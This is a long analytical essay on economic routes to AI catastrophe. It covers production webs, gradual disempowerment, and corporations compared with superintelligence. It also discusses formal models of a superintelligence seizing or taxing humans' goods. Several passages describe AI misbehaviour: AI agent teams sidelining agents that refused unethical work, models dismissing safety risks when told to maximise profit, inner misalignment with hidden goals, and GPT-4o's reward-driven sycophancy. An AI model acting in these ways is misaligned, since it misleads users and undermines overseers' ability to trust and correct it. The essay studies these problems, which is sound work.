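Scott Alexander had described a similar future in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay on his blog. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots because each replacement is profitable. An automated fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies, and nothing the company does is connected to what a human wants.

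Unlike Pueyo, Alexander has trouble seeing how this could happen. He imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses the robots to produce steel. The two could trade forever and cover the universe in steel and robots. But the earliest companies exist to sell things to people, the next ones exist to supply those companies, and so on, so nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. Humans also own the earliest companies, so they should remain "the stockholders of last resort" however many companies own one another.

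The remaining risk is accidents. Alexander mentions two pricing algorithms that once reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than $20 million. He also worries about long chains of companies in which each serves the next slightly badly. If each link preserved 99% of the original purpose, a chain of 100 links would preserve only 37%. Real companies notice some of these errors because customers complain when they get the wrong product, but an automated customer whose own purpose had drifted might not complain.

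Alexander's more serious concern is regulation. Companies already look for loopholes in laws that reduce their profits. A superintelligent company told to maximise shareholder value without breaking a list of laws would find loopholes that no legislator had imagined. It might even kill its shareholders, because the value of their shares is not the same as their welfare. At that point the AI would be following a badly written instruction instead of doing what its owners want, which is an ordinary case of misalignment. Alexander doubted that the future would look like this, because he expected a superintelligence to transform the world before anyone had built an entire economy around such companies.

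### The production web

The computer scientist Andrew Critch tells the story in more detail in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Technology companies start selling software to help managers, who find that it can do nearly all their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, in mining, construction, power and manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They make goods so cheaply that nobody can show in court that they have harmed consumers. By the time people realise that the companies aren't serving them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The machines then use up or destroy things that humans need but machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

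Critch tells this story three times. In the second version, companies automate engineering before management. In the third, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and the stricter countries either follow or lose importance. All three versions end the same way, because competitive pressure to produce keeps leading to more automation, whoever takes the next step.

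Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop one person. Likewise, making one company careful might achieve little, while a rule for all companies might be both easier to obtain and more effective. He thinks both approaches are probably necessary.

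The production web is a weaker example of perfectly obedient AI than it first appears. In Critch's story, the companies' real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that training happened to produce. An automated chief executive that had the same goals as its shareholders would warn them that the oxygen was running out, and would work as hard to save the oxygen as it does to build factories.

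The scenario is still possible despite this objection if the owners stop asking. Suppose each board spends one day a week reviewing its AI's decisions, and a company that skips the review can make deals 20% faster. Each board tells its AI to proceed without the review. Once all the boards have done this, no company is faster than the others, and every board has lost control of details it cares about, even though the AIs have obeyed every instruction. Each board would rather have kept its reviews, but only if its rivals kept theirs too.

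That explains how owners could lose track of their companies, but it less clearly explains extinction. For extinction to follow, the boards would have to fail for years to reach an agreement while the danger became obvious, even though they had a great deal to gain from one and obedient superintelligent advisers to help them draft it.

Losing their economic role would endanger people even if the automated companies that replaced them meant no harm. If these companies could run everything from mines to banks by themselves, people could no longer bargain by withholding their labour or spending. The companies' waste and their use of land and water could then make the planet uninhabitable, unless they agreed to protect the environment and support people regardless of what people produce. Grey and Segerie, whose textbook includes the production web as a scenario, class such dangers as systemic.

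### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to culture and the state. People have some explicit control over institutions, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. But institutions also have their own reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, that reason weakens. This can happen through many small improvements in AI, without any system trying to seize power.

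The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, or absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area cause losses in the others. Companies with most of the money can influence laws and pay for most of the culture. A culture in which people admire AI and distrust human judgement will make it easier to hand over more decisions.

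A government could redistribute income by taxing the companies and paying everyone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would put a much greater burden on the state. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but a person who lived entirely on government payments would have nothing to fall back on if the payments stopped. The government would also need its citizens less than any government before it.

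Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, gives the most detailed reply, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He grants that people will stop earning wages, but considers where the income would go instead. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition could push those wages down to the cost of running a computer, because companies can quickly make more computers. If AI systems earn more than that, governments can tax those wages at over 50%.

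Davidson therefore expects a few people to become extremely powerful, and sees little reason to think they would lose control too. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and dozens of people run them. If AI is aligned, truthful AI advisers can warn these people where their rivalry is heading and help them reach agreements. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite technically aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

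This is a good reply to the claim that everyone loses power, but it leaves plenty of risk. If a few dozen people controlled everything forever, that would be an existential catastrophe too. Davidson also thinks people will have time to respond because the process is gradual. But if power is moving to a small elite, the people with the most reason to respond are losing their ability to do so.

It also matters whom an AI is aligned with. A ministry's AI might serve the ministry as an institution and treat the minister as one more official to manage. A formal title does not guarantee power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in what it collects. Kings did not give up their power easily, though. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to him. If presidents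 and billionaires resist as hard as kings did, the loss of control will look less gradual and more like the AI takeover that risk researchers already worry about.

Davidson also constructs the strongest version of the argument he can. In it, about 20 companies in several rival blocs build leading AI systems, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. The systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully truthful. People buy the ones that flatter them and play down distant risks, and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Those who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected. But it depends on AI being moderately misaligned, and he suspects that wouldn't last, because people would have millions of AI systems working on the misalignment.

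*How to Count AIs* (2026) briefly addresses the objection. It proposes "A-corps", corporations meant to make AI agents legally accountable, and acknowledges that successful ones would accumulate resources. It argues that the returns from automation have to flow somewhere, that governments can redistribute them, and that humans will still be able to vote and regulate. But this assumes that governments will keep listening to voters they don't need, which is the point in dispute. The A-corp also seems uncomfortably close to Pueyo's company with no effective owners. If he is right about selection, a law that let AI systems build up wealth in their own corporations would remove one of the main obstacles to it.

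In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers gradual disempowerment a major problem even if the world survives every more sudden danger, and he knows of no good solution.

### Prosperity without democracy

Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, thinks literal extinction is a remote possibility. He uses "extinction" to mean the end of democracy in the United States, and he argues that AI could cause it by working as intended. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that most people will be better off materially.

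He borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner, in which a machine had political effects because it succeeded. In the 1950s, researchers at a California university developed a mechanical tomato harvester. It worked very well, but only large growers could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared.

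Butterick expects AI companies to replace a large part of the workforce, then give people cheap or free goods and services to keep public support. The safety net would pass from the government to private companies. The American constitution prevents a government from stopping someone's unemployment benefit for criticising the government, but a company can generally drop a customer for criticising the company. Citizens who depended on AI companies for food and medicine would also hesitate to vote for anyone who wanted to restrain them. In 2023, according to Butterick, the US government got 48% of its revenue from income taxes and 36% from other payroll taxes, so mass unemployment would weaken the government just as people needed it most.

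Butterick doesn't think most capitalists would do well either. A law firm that replaces its lawyers with AI saves money at first, but its competitors can buy the same AI, and so can its clients. Pueyo also thinks the wealthy shouldn't expect to be exempt, though in Butterick's version the owners of a handful of AI companies would still be very rich.

His main evidence comes from petrostates, countries whose wealth is concentrated in oil or gas. Their governments can live off the resource and need little from taxpayers, so taxpayers have less power over them. *Position* (2026), a position paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It exaggerates when it describes most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. As Butterick points out, the Gulf monarchies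 give their citizens housing, healthcare and public-sector jobs. Citizens there still cannot vote the ruler out.

Petrostates are also limited evidence about what would happen to an established democracy, because many of them were never democratic. Venezuela was a democracy from 1958 until the 1990s, and oil money helped Hugo Chávez take control of its institutions. Norway discovered oil in the 1960s, now has a public fund of more than $2 trillion, and is still a robust democracy. Butterick thinks the United States would struggle to copy Norway, because Norway has had 50 years of careful preparation and oversight. That seems right, and it suggests that much depends on what a country's institutions are like before the money arrives.

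### Capitalism or competition?

Many critics would blame all of these futures on capitalism. O'Neill and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said of rich people using AI to replace workers, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". One way to test this explanation is to replace the private companies in each scenario with state-owned ones in rival countries.

Pueyo's arithmetic also applies to countries that have no shareholders. Suppose two such countries each earn 10% a year on their national capital, and one spends 30% of its earnings on its citizens while the other reinvests everything. After 50 years the second country has about four times as much capital as the first, just as the second company did. If military strength depends on the size of the economy, the first country may feel forced to spend less on its citizens. A single world government, or a single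 company that owned everything, would have no rival to fall behind. Pueyo's scenario therefore needs competition, and capitalism is only one source of it.

The same is true of the production web, in which countries already compete to attract companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how, through decisions that each seem sensible at the time, companies hand control to AI to avoid losing business and governments come to rely on automated defence because a force without AI would be outmatched.

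Alexander's scenario depends more on capitalism, since its danger comes partly from giving a superintelligence the goal of maximising shareholder value. But a central planner could make a similar mistake by telling an AI to maximise steel production. Gradual disempowerment does not strictly require capitalism or competition. A government without rivals might still neglect citizens whose work it no longer needed, though competition would make neglect more tempting.

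Butterick calls AI a "capitalist instrument", and his prediction that companies will take over the safety net does require them to be private. But his best evidence suggests that the danger doesn't depend on private ownership. Venezuela's national oil company belongs to the state, and so did the company that Norway created to develop its oil. Public ownership helped Chávez but didn't harm Norwegian democracy. The danger in petrostates comes from a large income that rulers can collect without their citizens' help, and a government that owned all the AI in the country would have such an income.

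Competition between companies is also easier to control than competition between countries. A government can tax every company within its borders or require them all to keep humans involved in decisions, so that none falls behind the others by complying. No authority can impose such rules on the United States and China, so the two would have to agree to them, and each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

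## Are corporations or capitalism already a misaligned superintelligence?

Ownerless companies and production webs would need AI more capable than today's, but several writers think corporations, or the market as a whole, already behave like the runaway machine in the paperclip story. The likeness is real and useful as a warning, but it can't show that AI is safe. Companies are also now removing some of the differences between corporations and such a machine that have kept corporations under control.

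### From the single company to the whole market

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) starts from a standard textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A corporation fits this definition. It has goals and plans, it keeps its knowledge in databases and in its employees' heads, and it can overrule its most powerful member, as Apple did when it fired Steve Jobs in 1985. Kuipers thought the risk of robots taking over was very small, and he feared subjugation by corporations rather than extinction.

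But he put governments, unions and churches in the same "genus" as businesses. He also pointed out that American directors may consider workers, customers and the environment if they can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interests, so the law gives them more discretion than many people believe.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang brought the idea to a much larger audience in December 2017 with *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a machine could outwit humanity and yet never do what almost every adult has done, which is to stop and ask whether its plan is a good idea. He calls this ability "insight". Then he realised that corporations behave the same way as the machine. The people who run them could stop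 and ask, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it.

Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, gave a talk on the subject the same month. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, Stross (2018) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". His best point is that companies with very different purposes all pursue money. A company may exist to brew beer or sell life insurance, but without revenue it goes bust or a bigger company takes it over. Making money is therefore an instrumental goal, an intermediate goal that helps with almost any final one, and some companies pursue it by bending the rules in their favour.

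Regulators restrain corporations imperfectly. Some agencies come to be run by people from the industry they regulate, and some rules come too late. The EU required websites to give notice of cookies in 2011, when trackers already had other ways to follow users. Regulation gave cars seat belts and crumple zones, but road accidents still kill about 1.25 million people a year, by Stross's figure.

*Feeding the Beast* (Leggett, 2021) makes the largest claim, that the capitalist market itself is the superintelligence and is almost certainly an existential threat. A market takes in supply and demand and works out an allocation that no human could plan. Leggett argues that three features direct it towards a single goal, the return on capital. Limited liability lets shareholders ignore any loss beyond what they invested, company law makes managers put shareholders first, and competition gives more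 capital to whichever companies earn most from it. The market therefore values people and the environment only as far as they help produce a return.

Kuipers's reading of the law casts doubt on the claim about managers. A bigger problem is that a market can't plan. A superintelligence that cared only about the return on capital would hardly have allowed corporation tax, antitrust law or compulsory seat belts. Leggett replies that the market protects itself by buying politicians and regulation. Companies do buy influence, but often for different ends, and they sometimes lose.

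### A warning or a reason to relax

The comparison is sound as a warning. An organisation can skilfully pursue a measurable goal and neglect everything the goal leaves out, even when its members know better. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 blog post, asks whether pursuing profit was for a long time close to, but not the same as, improving people's lives. AI researchers similarly worry that a system that learns a rough measure of what people want may serve them well until it becomes powerful enough for the difference to matter.

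Other people use the comparison to dismiss the fear of AI. Chiang thinks the fears are sincere but do not reflect a real threat. In his view, technologists expect a superintelligence to pursue its goals without restraint because that is how they run their companies. The forum post *We shouldn’t fear superintelligence because it already exists* reaches a similar conclusion by praising markets. It argues that they are already more intelligent than unorganised humans, at least at producing goods and services.

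Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, published on Slate Star Codex. He accepts the likeness, and adds evolution and electoral politics as other processes that optimise for something other than human values, but he rejects the inference. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build any.

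He also rejects the psychological argument. Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming, and some people in Hollywood have behaved terribly, but their behavior isn't evidence about carbon dioxide. Nor did the worry about AI start with Silicon Valley's billionaires, since Bostrom developed it at Oxford. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström agrees in *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018). Capitalism exists and superintelligence doesn't yet, but that doesn't mean only capitalism is dangerous.

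Chiang's own example also weakens his argument. He thinks a truly intelligent machine would probably question its goal. But the corporations he describes keep pursuing their goal even though they are full of people who can question it. If insight does so little to restrain an organisation whose members have it, we shouldn't count on it to restrain a machine.

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One, komponisto, wrote that Chiang was really arguing about capitalism, which he considered dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that billionaires consider AI dangerous. This argument doesn't imply that AI is safe. Another, yodelyak, thought the two dangers were connected, because the companies most likely to build a self-improving AI care about little except money.

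These readers are right about most of the essay. Chiang wanted companies to behave better than the AIs they fear, without abandoning capitalism, and that would be good advice whether or not AI is dangerous. But he also denied that the threat was real, and Alexander was entitled to answer him.

Chiang has since made a separate case against an "intelligence explosion", meaning endless recursive self-improvement. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* summarises this argument, which is at least about AI and doesn't need the comparison with corporations. But AI's growing role in building its successors makes his doubts harder to share.

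Katja Grace offers sceptics a better argument in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She takes the standard argument for AI risk and replaces the AI systems with corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning they ought to be an existential threat, but hardly anyone thinks they are. The obvious answer is that corporations consist of humans, or that they aren't clever or coherent enough. Grace says the original argument would then have to mention those features. She still thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern.

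*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that Grace should have looked at governments too. The American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company, and governments have built nuclear arsenals that they apparently came close to using several times. So the record of large human organisations as a whole is less reassuring than that of companies alone. This broader record doesn't support blaming capitalism, because the Soviet Union built one of the largest arsenals.

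### Where corporations fall short

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, describes most of the missing features. Companies are superhuman at work they can divide up. No single engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. But in 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have done little better at Go than to pick its strongest player. Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against a team of people from all over the world.

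Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, uses a simple model to explain why extra people help so little. In the model, a company asks many people for a strategy and adopts the best one. Suppose each person's ideas score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The best of 10 independent ideas will then score about 123 on average, the best of 100 about 138, and the best of 1,000 about 149. Each tenfold increase in people brings a smaller improvement.

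Even this is optimistic, because somebody at the top has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake. The move more or less won the game, but a committee of human experts would probably have rejected it.

Companies also can't think faster than their staff. As AISafety.info points out, no number of humans could program an operating system in one minute. Miles compares a company to a disk sent by post, which carries a lot of data but takes days to arrive. He thinks this slowness is a big part of why governments can keep companies under control.

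Companies are also poor at self-improvement. They can't redesign their employees' brains, and according to Yudkowsky, few have even set up internal markets where staff bet on forecasts, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers.

Employees also have their own interests, which makes coordination difficult. An executive may turn down a profitable crime because she is the one who would go to prison. A superintelligence could instead run many copies of itself that all wanted the same thing. A comment on Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* adds that big corporate conspiracies tend to leak.

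Most importantly, a company's members can refuse to carry out its plans. Yudkowsky grants that tobacco companies have acted like psychopaths, but even their employees might refuse to turn everyone, themselves included, into paperclips. A company that became dangerous would also face rivals, governments and a public who think as fast as its members do.

This answers Grace fairly well, but it compares a real institution with an imagined machine that has every advantage, so it shows how dangerous such a machine would be, not how likely anyone is to build one. Refusal also restrains a single company better than it restrains a market. If one company's staff turn down a profitable but harmful job, the customer can go to another company. Almost everyone would refuse to end the world, but people are unlikely to be asked so directly.

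Yudkowsky calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or improbable. That seems too strict, because someone like yodelyak can take superintelligence seriously and still think that the pursuit of profit is the main reason it would go wrong.

### When AI does the company's thinking

Miles kept the comparison simple by leaving out companies that use AI, but that is no longer possible. Any company can now play superhuman Go by running a program. AI companies have also begun to improve the minds that do their work, because they use AI agents for much of the research that produces better agents.

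AI speeds up a decision process the most when it replaces the last person involved. Suppose a decision passes through ten people who each take a day. If AI systems that need one minute each replace nine of them, the decision takes about one day instead of ten. If an AI system replaces the tenth person too, the decision takes ten minutes, which is about 145 times faster. A company that wants faster decisions therefore has the most to gain from removing the only person left who could object.

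AI systems can object too, and developers train them to refuse harmful requests. But this training may work less well in an organisation of AI agents than in a single system. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents that ran on the same model. They based ten of the tasks on enforcement actions by American regulators. One of these asked for a plan to raise a regional bank's profits. In the real case, the lender had raised its profits through discriminatory lending.

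On average, the teams did better on the business goals than single agents but followed the developer's ethical rules less closely. When some agents refused to take part in a consulting job, the others stopped emailing them and finished it. Refusals explain only part of the difference. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points of that gap remained after the researchers removed every refusal. They attribute the gap mainly to the division of labour, because an agent with one narrow part of a job can overlook a rule that the whole job breaks.

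The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and they don't claim that every model has this problem. Opus 4.1 is far behind today's models. Still, the experiment undermines the assumption that an organisation will be as scrupulous as its members. It also suggests that AI teams are not yet the perfectly coordinated copies Yudkowsky had in mind, since the agents that behaved well failed to correct the others.

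*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) reports an MIT experiment that comes even closer to Chiang's complaint about insight. Eight models reviewed documents from a fictional manufacturer. In one document, workplace safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were still below the official reporting threshold. In some trials, each model also received an instruction to maximise profitability, with a reminder not to escalate routine matters or miss serious risks.

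Over 3,600 trials, that instruction made the models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the danger. They recommended telling the board 60.5% of the time instead of 74.4%. They had nearly always identified the risk, and in their written reasoning they often acknowledged it and then cited profit to justify dismissing it.

We can't conclude that AI systems are worse than human managers, because So's study didn't include any humans, and many managers would probably do the same. Three of the eight models hardly changed their judgements, so developers may be able to train this behaviour away. All the models also raised the alarm about clear dangers, such as an immediate fire hazard. The worry is about dangers that look ambiguous at the time, which could easily include an existential risk.

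Lawyers have drawn a more practical lesson from the comparison. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Roberto Tallarita's view that AI alignment is "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance", which is how to make managers serve the people they work for. Corporate law has tools for this, and *How to Count AIs* suggests that courts could dissolve a misaligned AI corporation or confiscate its assets. That might work against an AI system that is slower than the court or can't hide its money. But Stross expected the law to cope even worse with true AIs than it does with corporations, because the AIs would change too fast, and automating companies speeds them up without speeding up the courts.

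### What to vary in a risk model

The comparison reveals a possible modelling mistake, though not how likely an AI catastrophe is. Companies have done a great deal of harm without ending the world, partly because people made the decisions in them. A model that treats companies as permanently human-run assumes that this record will continue even if people no longer make those decisions.

Kuipers's idea that companies could exist without workers or shareholders suggests one variable, the share of decisions that a person can still veto. Stross's complaint that rules come late suggests another, how fast companies move relative to their regulators. Both can change a lot under capitalism, and both apply equally to an army or a government ministry.

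So's experiment offers a rough way to include the goals that organisations give their AI systems in a risk analysis. Suppose a warning must pass three AI reviewers to reach the board, and each passes it on as often as the models in the experiment recommended telling the board. If their judgements are independent, the warning gets through 41% of the time without the profit instruction and 22% with it. The drop would be smaller if the reviewers were copies of one model, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

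It is less clear that this makes the economic system the right variable. In a follow-up test with four models, So tried other goals. Telling the models to maximise growth or efficiency made them 9.7 points more likely to dismiss a danger, about the same as telling them to maximise profit (8.3 points), while a safety goal had almost no effect. A post-growth economy would have little use for the growth instruction, but a public hospital could easily tell its AI to maximise efficiency.

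## Can the technical problem be analysed apart from the economic one?

Many AI safety researchers accept that companies are rushing to build AI but still think that critics of capitalism are discussing a different problem. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give a superintelligence a goal, and a workers' cooperative would face the same difficulty as a company. If that difficulty is the core of the danger, researchers can study the technical causes separately and leave the economic ones to others.

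Two causes can combine without influencing each other. The area of a field depends on both its length and its width, but one surveyor can measure the length and another the width, then multiply the results. Working separately would cause errors if making the field longer also made it narrower. The dispute about separability is largely about whether changing the technical side of AI risk also changes the economic side, or the reverse.

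### The same problem under any owner

The case for separability starts from two ideas that Bostrom made well known. The orthogonality thesis holds that a very capable agent could have almost any goal, because skill at reaching goals doesn't determine what the goals are. Instrumental convergence, which makes the paperclip machine dangerous, is the tendency to seek resources and self-preservation whatever the final goal is. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives the example of an AI that cleans a factory, which is far more likely to succeed if it can amass the supplies it needs.

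Neither idea depends on who owns the AI. Suppose a country has no private companies and its health ministry tells a superintelligence to shorten hospital waiting lists. The AI would do better at this with more money and computers, and worse if the minister could switch it off, so it would have the same reasons to gain power as a company's AI that makes paperclips.

The ministry's engineers would face the same two technical difficulties. They might give the AI the wrong goal, which researchers call outer misalignment. Or they might reward the right goal but get an AI that has learned a different one that happens to produce good behaviour during training. This is called inner misalignment, and it is hard to detect because an AI with a hidden goal has a reason to behave well until training is over.

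These arguments show that the problem could arise under any economic system, but not that it would be equally likely under all of them. It could be more likely where developers save money by spending less on safety.

### Lowering the alignment tax and paying it

Paul Christiano, who according to the podcast AXRP (2021) once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition is deliberately narrow, so an aligned AI can still make mistakes or serve a bad person.

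Christiano also suggested dividing work on the alignment tax, the extra cost of building an aligned system, into reducing the tax, by finding methods that are cheaper to align, and getting developers to pay it. For the second, the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* mentions persuading individual developers and helping groups of them to coordinate. Both approaches apply between two extremes that LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes. In the best case, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to release an unaligned system. In the worst case, aligning a system destroys all of its usefulness, so people must choose between unaligned AI and no AI.

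Suppose building an aligned version of a model takes six extra months, and developers will accept a delay of only two. Engineers could solve the problem by cutting the delay to two months, or lawmakers could by making every developer wait six. Engineers could also cut the delay to four months while lawmakers raised the wait to four. The two groups would hardly need to coordinate.

This arrangement also has practical advantages. A finding about which training methods produce which goals will probably still apply after the next election, while advice on how to regulate today's companies may not. People who are good at mathematics but bad at politics can make progress on the technical half without predicting what governments will do.

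Carlsmith made a similar distinction in 2025 between how hard the problem is and how competently society responds to it. This improves on his six premises of 2021, the third of which combined the difficulty of alignment and the attractiveness of a flawed product in one number. His definition of success still depends on both difficulty and competence, however. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* lists conditions that include avoiding a bad form of AI takeover and also building the dangerous kind of AI, so a society that avoided takeover by never building superintelligence would not have solved the problem. Even a society that knew exactly how to align superintelligence might fail through carelessness.

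The division works best if engineers state the tax in months or in lost performance. For the company in the earlier testing example, a six-month alignment tax would cost $900 million, or $1.8 billion if stronger competition doubled the cost of delay. Engineers can measure the delay without knowing anything about the market, but they can't tell from its length alone whether the company will accept it.

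### When property rules stop mattering

The economist Tyler Cowen complained that, in about 20 years of discussion, nobody had produced a formal model of existential risk from AI. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a post on LessWrong, responds with the simplest market model that economists teach.

The market has *n* consumers and *m* goods. Consumer *i* starts with a positive amount *e*ᵢⱼ of each good *j*. Each consumer's satisfaction is a continuous, concave function of the goods consumed, and every consumer prefers more of every good. At prices *p*ⱼ, each consumer buys the bundle they like best among those they can afford. In equilibrium, the total amount of each good in these bundles equals the amount that exists. At least one such equilibrium exists under these conditions.

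Consumer 1 is now a superintelligence that can kill everyone else before trading begins and take their goods. It chooses *k* = 1 to do so and *k* = 0 to leave them alone. The total value of what it consumes is then

(1 − *k*) × (value of its own goods) + *k* × (value of everybody's goods).

According to the theorem, there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everybody, and no other equilibrium gives the AI more satisfaction. In the proof, an AI that kills everyone consumes all the goods there are, so no pattern of trade could give it more of anything.

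Suppose the economy contains 100 tonnes of steel and 100 units of energy, and the AI owns 10 of each. If a tonne of steel costs the same as a unit of energy, the AI could trade 5 units of energy for 5 tonnes of steel, which would give it 15 tonnes of steel and leave it 5 units of energy. If it killed everyone, it would have 100 of each. It would gain the same amount whether shareholders, workers or the state owned the other 90%.

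Here the technical problem separates completely from the economic one, because the distribution of property doesn't affect the result. But this is only because, in the model, the AI can seize everything, loses nothing by trying, always wants more, and gains nothing from people being alive. The post leaves the question of whether an AI could in fact kill everyone to a separate debate, and admits that adding the option to the model "feels almost like cheating".

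Competition also affects the solutions the post discusses. One is to build an AI that can be satisfied and would therefore have no need to take more. The post is optimistic about this, but warns that people may prefer to deploy AIs without such limits, and that the limited ones would have less influence on the world. Whether anyone builds the safer kind therefore depends on the market.

One reader objected that people in the model own goods but don't produce any. If they did, the AI might get more by letting them live and work. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, builds his model around production. Cowen presented it as a serious contribution in *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), on his blog Marginal Revolution.

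Thompson's superintelligence makes paperclips, cares nothing for people and wants their zinc. If a government can punish theft at a cost lower than the harm from the theft, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but people can flee to the territory of a rival AI, it takes only some of the zinc so that they stay. If people have nowhere to go, it may still tax them instead of taking everything, because they will produce little once they have lost everything. Taxing is better for the AI if

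δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where *S* is what it gets by taking everything now, *s* is what it can take each year afterwards, *T* is the yearly tax, and δ is how much it values next year's zinc relative to this year's.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *S* is 100 tonnes, *s* is 10 tonnes and *T* is 40 tonnes. The AI then taxes people rather than stealing from them if δ is at least two thirds. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 tonnes in today's terms and theft is worth 190. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 80 tonnes and theft is worth 110. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

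He argues that even an AI with only one chance to take zinc might pay for it in advance if people refuse to produce a surplus that it could steal. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

The weak point of his argument is that it relies on *s* being small. If the AI could take the mines and run them with robots that produced 60 tonnes a year, theft would be worth 640 tonnes at δ = 0.9, and people would not be safe however patient the AI was. Thompson replies that the AI's computing power would be too valuable to spend on mundane work, so it would leave such work to people. But the AI could build simple machines for this work, and those machines could use the land and energy that people now use. People are safe only while they produce more from these resources than the machines would.

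Thompson also accepts that, even in his good outcomes, the AI might enslave people, and he takes comfort in the idea that a patient slave owner would provide healthcare. Permanent slavery would still be an existential catastrophe.

The two models differ mainly in what people can still do for or to the AI. If they can do nothing, property rules are irrelevant and only alignment helps. If courts can still punish an AI, or people can take their work elsewhere, institutions matter even when alignment has failed. In Thompson's second case, competition between AIs protects people, so ending every kind of competition would remove that protection.

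In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Balázs Szentes (2024) describes an economy in which machines make new machines. As a benchmark, he shows that market prices can lead even badly misaligned machines to use resources efficiently if humans can precisely understand and predict what every machine will do. Understanding machines is a technical problem, so how well the economy works can depend on how well that problem is solved.

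### Training that rewards approval

The influence also runs the other way, because developers tend to reward what their customers like.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and started to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It attributed the model's behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback.

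A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. OpenAI trains a model on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

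A small change of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented scores, that an honest answer gets 8 points on the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 on the main signal and 9 from users. If the users' points count for a quarter as much as the main signal's, the honest answer scores higher, 9.25 to 8.25. If they count for three quarters as much, the flattering answer scores higher, 12.75 to 11.75, and training will make the model more likely to flatter.

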